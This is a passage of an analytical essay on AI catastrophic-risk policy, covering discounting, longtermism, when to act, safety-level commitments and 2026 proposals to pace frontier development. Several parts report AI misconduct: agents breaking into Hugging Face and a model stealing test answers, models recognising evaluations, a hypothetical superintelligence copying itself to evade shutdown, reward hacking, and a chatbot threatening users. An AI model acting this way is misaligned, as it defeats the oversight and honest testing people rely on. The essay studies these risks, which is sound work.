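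Without discounting, Policy B is worse than Policy A only if it lowers the risk by less than 1 in 8 million. With a 5% annual discount rate, the threshold is about 1 in 3 million. Discounting therefore changes the threshold by less than a factor of three, while estimates of the risk from AI can differ a hundredfold and nobody has measured how much any law or research programme would reduce it. So disagreements about a danger 20 years away are mostly about how probable it is and how much anyone can do about it now.

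This conclusion fails over long periods. At a 5% discount rate, Policy B falls behind Policy A once the catastrophe is more than about 184 years away, even though the catastrophe would kill just as many people. The conclusion can also fail at 20 years if the two policies are close. Suppose Policy B works by slowing AI down, and the delay causes 5 million deaths in the next few years because new medicines arrive later. Policy B still comes out 3 million lives ahead without discounting, but 2 million behind at 5%. The rate also makes an enormous difference if we count the generations that would never exist after an extinction, since most of them would have lived centuries from now.

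### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill count those generations in full. They call their version of longtermism "strong" and take the far future to begin about 100 years from now. They claim that in the most important decisions, the best options do far more good in the far future than before it. They also claim that people have a duty to choose such options, because so much is at stake, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and the choice breaks no serious moral rule.

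Greaves and MacAskill's calculation for AI assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. The spending would then lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion people in each century, 100 trillion people are still to come, and every $100 saves 100 lives in expectation. If people might also settle space or create conscious digital minds, their main estimate is a trillion lives per $100. By comparison, spending $100 on mosquito nets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future.

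Greaves and MacAskill admit that the percentages for AI are judgements without hard quantitative evidence. But their argument is stronger for AI than for other dangers in one respect, because it doesn't depend only on preventing extinction. Many people think that extinction, however terrible for those it kills, does no wrong to people who never exist. A misaligned superintelligence, or a dictator who controlled one, might rule a vast population for as long as civilisation lasts. Someone who sees no value in creating more people can still want the people living under that rule to have good lives.

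Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. At 1% a year, an endless future with a steady population counts for about as much as its first hundred years would without discounting. On the Earth-bound estimate, the number of lives saved per $100 would then fall from 100 to about 0.01, fewer than the mosquito nets save for the same money.

### The case from people now alive

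Concern about AI doesn't depend on whether later harms count for less. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue for it using the method US agencies apply to road safety. The agencies estimate how much Americans will pay to avoid a small risk of death, for instance from the extra wages that dangerous jobs offer, and convert that into a value per life saved. The Department of Transportation's values for 2021 ranged from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

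Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at the lowest value per life. Discounted at 7% for the full ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth buying even for a government that ignores foreigners and future generations.

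Most of the package is for pandemics, and AI gets at most $10 billion. By the same method, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 52,000 over the decade. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that, if AI progress is slow, there is a 0.08% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. Even if the risk of a still larger catastrophe were as low as 0.08%, the spending would need to remove only about a fortieth of that risk to pay for itself.

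The weak point is the assumed effect of the package. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ wherever we are uncertain, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the claim is still a guess. They also describe their AI estimates as the most speculative of the three, and those estimates predate the recent advances.

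Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they advise against basing government policy on it because it "overshoots". A government that took it literally might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as longtermist policy would, and that governments should fund refuges and similar projects only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them.

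### Thorstad's doubts about the numbers

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists overstate the value of preventing extinction, even if they are right to count future people equally. *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries of life in expectation, because humanity will probably die out soon. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand. In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of life, however high the initial risk.

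A pessimist can avoid this result by assuming the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, the same cut is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries instead, the cut is worth 2.8. Thorstad is not convinced by the usual reasons to expect a short dangerous period, such as growing wisdom or space settlement.

But he sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger by helping civilisation manage its other risks. A critic's reply, *Space settlement and the time of perils*, says this omission "puts a big asterisk on his argument", and for AI the criticism is fair. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, stresses that nobody knows how dangerous later centuries will be. Suppose that after this century the risk is equally likely to stay at 20% per century or fall to 0.1%. Cutting this century's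 risk by a tenth is then worth about ten centuries, and nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that the risk falls.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that calculations often treat one danger as if it were the only one. He reworks a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes. One version of the estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Once he allows for a 20% risk of extinction from all causes each century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme protects only the present century, it rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The same correction applies to AI, since making AI safe won't protect people from other dangers, such as nuclear war.

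These objections lower the estimated value of the distant future. They barely affect the case for Policy B, because it benefits people who would otherwise die within 20 years. Thorstad also accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for people alive today.

His other argument does bear on Policy B. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts one of the main reasons for thinking an AI catastrophe likely, which is that AI systems with almost any aim would seek power. He says money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor a leading mathematical one shows this.

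As part of his evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer, and it refused to give everyone tumours for research. That is weak evidence, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when it has a task to finish. Thorstad's doubts may well justify a lower probability. If the risk were a hundred times smaller and Policy B still removed a tenth of it, the policy would avert 80,000 expected deaths. Discounted at 5% a year, that is about 30,000, still 30 times as many as Policy A would avert.

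### Betting on tiny probabilities

Policy A is certain to save 1,000 people, whereas Policy B makes no difference 999 times out of 1,000. Some people will prefer the certainty for reasons that may have nothing to do with time. Greaves and MacAskill give a much more extreme choice between saving 1,000 people for sure and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die and save no one. Philosophers call it fanatical to insist on such gambles, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this objection as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

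However, gambles of this kind are hard to refuse consistently. Imagine a long series of options that starts with saving 1,000 people for certain. Each option is very slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but would save many times more people. The last has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of success but would save far more than a quintillion people. Every step looks like an improvement. Someone who accepts the first option but rejects the last must at some step turn down an enormous gain because of a tiny drop in probability.

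Policy B is far less extreme than that. Cyclists wear helmets to guard against a risk of death of about one in a million on a 35-mile ride, and people don't consider this fanatical. If Policy B lowered the risk by only 1 in 2 million, it would still score higher than Policy A at a discount rate of 5% a year, but it would be reasonable to hesitate before choosing it, particularly since nobody can estimate a policy's effect that precisely.

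A government could avoid the problem by ignoring any measure with less than, say, a one in 100,000 chance of helping, but it might then reject measures that are useful in combination. A thousand separate safety measures might each lower the risk by one in a million and together do as much as Policy B, but a government that judged them one at a time would reject them all.

The problem is worse for private donors. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, a gift of $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. They concede that few everyday decisions depend on odds that small, and that the worry about fanaticism may be justified for an individual even if it is not for a society.

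## When must one act on a harm that has not yet come?

A government that accepts the case for Policy B still has to decide when to adopt it. If the catastrophe is 20 years away, the government could act this year or wait ten years for better evidence. Waiting makes sense if the danger may not be real and people would still have time to stop it if it is. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether people would have that time.

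### Two dilemmas about early action

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science policy, described the basic difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many businesses, habits and other technologies depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. A city in 1900 could easily have kept private cars out, but hardly anyone there could have foreseen smog, or suburbs where people can't buy milk without driving.

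Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem, so he advised decision-makers to assume they would get something wrong and to prefer choices whose errors they could detect early and correct easily. For AI, this advice doesn't always favour the same side. It counts against publishing a model's weights before anyone has fully tested its abilities, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. It also counts against setting up a regulator that later governments would struggle to reform.

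Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar problem, the evidence dilemma, in the 2025 and 2026 editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. In 2025 they wrote that measures based on limited evidence might be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for more evidence could leave society unprepared, or make prevention impossible if AI's abilities advanced suddenly. In 2026 they warned that early action can entrench measures that don't work.

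Waiting is dangerous for a different reason in each dilemma. Collingridge thought people lose control of a technology gradually, as it spreads. Bengio and colleagues add that people could lose it suddenly if a system's abilities leap ahead, perhaps before any customer has used it. Slow adoption by businesses gives people more time to deal with a hospital's growing dependence on AI, but not with an accident inside a laboratory.

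### Urgency and severity

A danger can be severe without being urgent. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by Chinese and foreign experts, rates severity and urgency separately. A situation is more urgent if harm is already frequent, similar harm can spread quickly, or little time remains to intervene. Its severity depends on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last, and whether anyone could reverse it. Different combinations of severity and urgency call for different responses.

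| | Consequences are local and correctable | Consequences are widespread or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |
| More urgent | Rapid response to contain the harm | Safeguards before deployment, and ways to intervene afterwards |

Fraud that uses AI to imitate the voices of senior US officials, which the FBI has recorded since April 2025, seems to belong in the lower left. Each fraud has few victims, but the method is easy to copy. AI's effect on young people's jobs probably belongs in the upper right. In South Korea, employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The Bank of Korea could not tell how much of the fall AI had caused, which is a reason to keep measuring. For advances that could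 lead to superintelligence, the World Internet Conference recommends safeguards before deployment and caution in research until developers have shown they can control the result.

The scheme has no numerical thresholds, so two people can place the same danger in different cells. Its idea of urgency also combines harm that is already happening with the time left to prevent more, although delay affects the two differently. A month's delay in stopping a fraud means another month of victims, whereas a month's delay in preventing a catastrophe may do no harm until the deadline for prevention passes, after which the measure is useless. Superintelligence has not harmed anyone, so it can be urgent only because that deadline may be near.

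### What waiting costs

A calculation shows how good later warnings would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and that if it is, it causes a loss of 1,000 unless someone acts. A safety measure costs 10 and prevents 80% of the loss. A government can take the measure now, or wait and take it only if it receives a warning.

Acting now brings a certain loss of 10 and a 10% chance of the remaining loss of 200, so the expected total loss is 10 + 20 = 30.

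The cost of waiting depends on q, the chance that a usable warning arrives in time if the danger is real. With a warning, the government pays 10 and still loses 200, or 210 altogether. Without one, it loses 1,000. If the danger is imaginary, it pays nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

0.1 × [210q + 1,000(1 − q)] = 100 − 79q

This is less than 30 only if q is greater than 70/79, or about 0.89. The threshold is so high because waiting saves at most 9 compared with acting now, since it costs 21 even with a warning that never fails. Without any warning, waiting costs 100, which is 70 more than acting now.

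The calculation assumes that the measure costs the same and works equally well at either time, that it does no damage beyond its cost, and that there are no false alarms. It also assumes that the government cares only about expected cost. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Waiting is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 100 − 79q | 0.89 |
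| The measure costs 50 at either time | 70 | 100 − 75q | 0.40 |
| Early action is poorly aimed and prevents only 40% | 70 | 100 − 79q | 0.38 |
| Early action permanently forfeits a benefit of 50 if the danger is imaginary | 75 | 100 − 79q | 0.32 |
| The danger has a 2% chance of being real | 14 | 20 − 15.8q | 0.38 |
| Late action costs 150 | 30 | 100 − 65q | Never |

The case for early action is therefore strong when a measure is cheap and likely to work, and much weaker when it is expensive or badly aimed. A measure that prevents nothing has an expected cost of 110, which is more than that of doing nothing. The row about a forfeited benefit matters for proposals to stop AI development, because a ban could delay medicines, and people who died without them could not be brought back if the danger turned out to be imaginary. If the government could lift the ban quickly and forfeit only 5, acting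 now would have an expected cost of 34.5, and waiting would need a q of about 0.83 to match it.

The last row illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. If late action costs more than 100, which is ten times the cost of early action, the government should act now even if it is sure to receive a warning.

Whether to act now also depends on how likely one thinks the danger is. If its probability were 1%, the expected loss would be 12 from acting now and 10 from doing nothing, so waiting would be better even if no warning could come. People who consider catastrophe very unlikely can therefore reasonably reject a measure that others consider overdue.

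A government that waits can still pay for monitoring to improve its warnings. If this raised q from 0.5 to 0.9, the cost of waiting would fall from 60.5 to 28.9. The monitoring would then be worth up to 31.6, about three times the cost of the safety measure.

### Would the warning be usable?

Nobody knows q for AI. For a warning to be usable, a sign of danger has to appear, someone has to recognise it, and people with the power to respond have to do so before the deadline. Each of these can fail. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the July 2026 break-in by agents OpenAI was running days before OpenAI connected the break-in with its own tests.

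Laboratory tests should provide earlier warnings than accidents do. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A reassuring result from a later test may therefore be weaker evidence than the same result from an earlier one.

People who are confident that there will be time often rely on what Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They argue that before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and lose the ability to switch it off. They conclude that people can prevent the catastrophe because they could intervene at any of these checkpoints. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version in 2019, advising anyone worried about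 a "Doomsday Computer" not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, suggested that people would notice if computers were exterminating them and turn the machines off, but by 2023 he had begun to warn of existential risk, mainly from misuse.

Having a chance to intervene does not mean the intervention will succeed. Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence is created would probably fail. The superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack its way to weapons, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. It could also make power grids and banks so dependent on it that switching it off would do enormous damage.

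Most of this follows from assuming a mind that outdoes people at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it applies less to the systems that will come before superintelligence. An off switch may still work on those. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. That prevented further harm, but the model had already stolen the answers to the test it was taking.

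The checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. Using it requires developers to recognise that they are about to create something dangerous, and then to agree not to create it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that developers will do either. New abilities have surprised the people who trained the models, and methods for looking inside a model can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. No laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, so Swoboda and colleagues see little reason to expect restraint when more money is at stake. Their pessimism about restraint now looks somewhat too strong, because Anthropic delayed a model in 2026, although it is much easier for one company to delay a model than for all of them to reach an agreement.

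### Resilience and lock-in

If warnings may fail, one can either restrict AI early or prepare society to withstand whatever happens. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer preparation in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world, and expect AI products to take time both to develop and to spread. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

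They therefore recommend resilience, a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. Resilience involves measures such as better-protected computer networks, hospitals that can work without them, and faster vaccine production. These would help against accidents and attackers, whether or not the attackers use AI, so nobody needs to predict which danger will come first. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, which in the example above means raising q.

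They object that early restriction could do harm if its premise is false. If AI is a normal technology, its worst effects will probably resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A law that allowed only a few trusted companies to build the most capable models would give those companies more power and make such effects worse. This is a serious objection to licensing schemes, and it corresponds to the table's row for early action that permanently forfeits something.

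It is weaker as an objection to preparing for unlikely disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they see as the median outcome, and they don't put probabilities on the alternatives. A person can accept their median and still think there is a 10% chance of something much worse, which in the example is enough to justify a modest precaution. Resilience can stop a smaller disaster from growing, but by definition nobody recovers from an existential one.

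William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue the opposite in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI that can do research might compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. That would raise many problems almost at once, from new weapons to the legal status of digital minds. They accept that it is reasonable to leave some of these problems until very capable AI can help solve them.

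Leaving a problem for later AI models to help solve won't work where there is a risk of lock-in, meaning that an early choice becomes very hard or impossible to reverse. If a small group used AI to seize a country, excellent advice from a later model would not help the population remove it. Whoever first took control of resources in space might likewise keep them. Some agreements are also easier to reach before anyone knows who will benefit from them. Countries that don't know which of them will lead in AI all have a reason to limit what the leader may do, but the eventual leader will have much less reason to accept limits once it knows it has won.

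MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on a speed of progress that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, but lock-in is a problem for both positions. Rules that leave frontier models to two licensed companies might produce the concentration of power that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, and those companies would then lobby to keep the rules. Before restricting anything early, a government should ask who would be able to lift the restriction and whether they would want to. A permanent licensing monopoly fails this test. A duty to report serious AI incidents passes easily because a legislature can repeal it, and it is useful whether progress is fast or slow.

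### Commitments that wait for a measurement

A company or government can also commit now to act later if a measurement reaches a set threshold. Testers check each new model for a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards ready before continuing. People who expect the ability next year and people who think it will never appear can both agree to this, because the sceptics expect never to need the safeguards.

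Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) traces this approach to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which other companies soon imitated. The policy assigned models to numbered safety levels with increasingly strict safeguards. Anthropic first applied level 3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. According to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures*, the company had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold but applied the safeguards as a precaution. That seems the right response to an uncertain measurement when a mistake would do far more harm than the safeguards.

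In 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3, including tests for early signs that a model was getting close. Obsolete found that when Claude Opus 4 came out, the policy then in force described the level 4 abilities in general terms but lacked those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the 2023 version was outdated.

The missing tests matter because a trigger is useful only if it leaves the developer time to prepare. If safeguards take a year to build and the developer discovers a dangerous ability only once a model has it, the developer must either stop for a year or break its promise.

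Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level in its own safety policy. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have met that definition, but OpenAI had not confirmed this as of late July. A company that interprets its own threshold has an interest in finding that its model has not crossed it.

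### The pacing proposals of 2026

Even a well-designed trigger is of little use if capabilities advance faster than safeguards. The proposals of 2026 address this by slowing, or "pacing", the development of frontier models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year, with an international authority to inspect the largest projects. It argued that people can't simply react to events when the risk is existential.

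"Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' letter of July 2026, said that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow down and asked for help in developing them. It did not call on anyone to slow down. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said they wanted the option of slowing down rather than a pause. This modest request is sensible because building the means to verify a slowdown takes time, and a company that slows down without verification can't know whether its competitors are doing the same.

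By September, Dario Amodei wanted an actual slowdown, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his estimate that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents might be capable of taking over large numbers of computers and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The article also reports his estimate that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments seek coordination with countries such as China. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing.

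#### A limit based on prediction

International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to measure such limits in a post on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower figures meaning better predictions. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a level of perplexity and other measurements that they would not pass until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He thought AI might produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027. He did not specify the milestone for monitoring or who would verify it.

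Pachocki also published OpenAI's previously private perplexity figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's explanation that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood. On 30 November Altman and Brockman built on the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could raise step by step as they showed that their safeguards were adequate.

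Anthropic's chief science officer answered OpenAI's proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity was not good enough by itself. Perplexity, also expressed as "loss", describes a model after pre-training, and reinforcement learning can then make the model far more capable without changing that figure. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models. The capability score in that comparison is Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests.

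| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the figure, and that a limit on pre-training alone would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can lead to reward hacking and misalignment. The table is strong evidence against using loss as the only limit, but it doesn't show that loss is useless as one limit among several. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements".

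Training computation, another common measure, has similar problems. Some laws set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than that to train.

Kaplan prefers to combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Kaplan would also track how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already published such figures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A combination would be harder to manipulate than a single number, but also harder for competitors to agree on.

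#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has also slowed down slightly on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies. The laws would also limit AI self-improvement and the general pace of development. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

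Anthropic moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was assigning more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, this is a rare case of a company delaying its own work for safety before any warning.

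It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that no outsider saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. The prospectus makes the delay more believable, since false statements to investors carry legal risk, but it also means that part of the announcement was already public.

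Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day waiting period absurdly short. He had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90, but now thinks 85 would have been fairer. If self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach the abilities he fears, as he supposes it might, the waiting periods would add only 12 weeks in total. Anthropic reasonably calls the rule an experiment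 and a small first step, but 12 weeks is far less than the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project welcomes the essay but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refuses, Lifland thinks the United States should resume research as slowly as it can without falling behind.

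The usual objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this danger is smaller than many people think, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. That gives the United States some room to act alone, but even a 14-month lead would barely cover the shorter end of Amodei's year or two and would fall far short of the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

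## Do present harms and later dangers share causes and remedies?

Slowing the development of frontier models might allow more time to prevent a later catastrophe, but it does not help a person whom hiring software has already rejected. If present harms and later dangers were one problem at different stages, the same work could reduce both, and governments and research funders would face an easier choice.

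Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped collect signatures for the one-sentence statement on extinction, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present harms and later dangers share root causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. For example, a health system wanted software to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the software measured need by past spending. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the software underestimated their needs. Another cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to be more efficient, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

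Present harms and later dangers do resemble each other. The health software and the boat-racing program both pursued an approximate measure of what people wanted, and many people fear that a superintelligence would do the same. Harms with such a general cause may still need different remedies, though. The health system can switch to a better measure of need, but that wouldn't teach anyone how to control a machine that outwits its makers. The claim that present and later harms are connected becomes more interesting when someone explains how one would lead to the other, either by weakening society or by spreading inside the models.

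### How smaller harms might add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which a superintelligence destroys humanity in one event. Accumulative risk is the chance that many smaller AI harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much. If the comparison holds, people who work on disinformation or surveillance are already working on existential risk.

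Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040, whose figures are not forecasts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, existing distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

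The story is less gradual than the theory behind it. It includes an attack that blacks out three continents, which would be a catastrophe at any time, and small laboratories that use AI to design deadlier pathogens. The smaller harms mostly remove society's defences against these large dangers.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Those connections explain how a local failure could become global, but not why the damage would be permanent. The pandemic disrupted almost every country, and most economies recovered within a few years. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of the theory, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that people survive. The argument about connectedness supports that version better.

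In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest claim about existential risk, which is easier to defend. They treat today's AI as a risk factor, meaning something that might never destroy humanity by itself but makes another danger more likely or leaves people less able to respond to it. The standard example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which could push them towards nuclear or biological weapons. AI might have a similar effect by changing who has power over whom. Countries that believe they are in an AI arms race may cooperate less and skip safety precautions. Technology companies can grow strong enough to resist regulation. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the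 country.

A risk factor can matter even if its effect is small. Suppose distrust raises the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone from 0.9% to 1.0%. Removing the distrust would then be worth as much as another policy that lowers the chance by the same amount. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace possible causal paths without estimating how much any of them adds to the risk. They also largely set aside ways AI might reduce existential risk, so their argument doesn't show whether AI increases that risk overall.

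### Losing control without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how an existential catastrophe could happen without a collapse or a machine rebellion. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Harmful ideologies have also been limited by their dependence on people, since those that ruin their believers tend to disappear with them.

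If AI systems could do the work people do now better and more cheaply, competition would push companies and governments to rely on people less. People would then lose influence they hardly notice having, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Governments that depend on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens than governments that depend on taxes, and a government funded by AI companies might become less responsive too.

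Kulveit and colleagues think that fixing one part of gradual disempowerment can make another part worse. For instance, a state might support people who lost their jobs to AI, but those people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

On Kasirzadeh's path, people would see blackouts, fraud and unrest, but gradual disempowerment could look like success for years, with rapid growth, less crime and better public services. Gradual disempowerment therefore only partly supports the idea that present harms and later dangers are one problem. It starts with useful products that people choose to buy, and it could happen even if a government stopped every case of AI fraud and discrimination. It also requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role, which nobody has built yet.

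Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some early evidence from ordinary conversations in *Who's in Charge?*. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for whether they might lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users asked Claude to script their messages to romantic partners, word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me".

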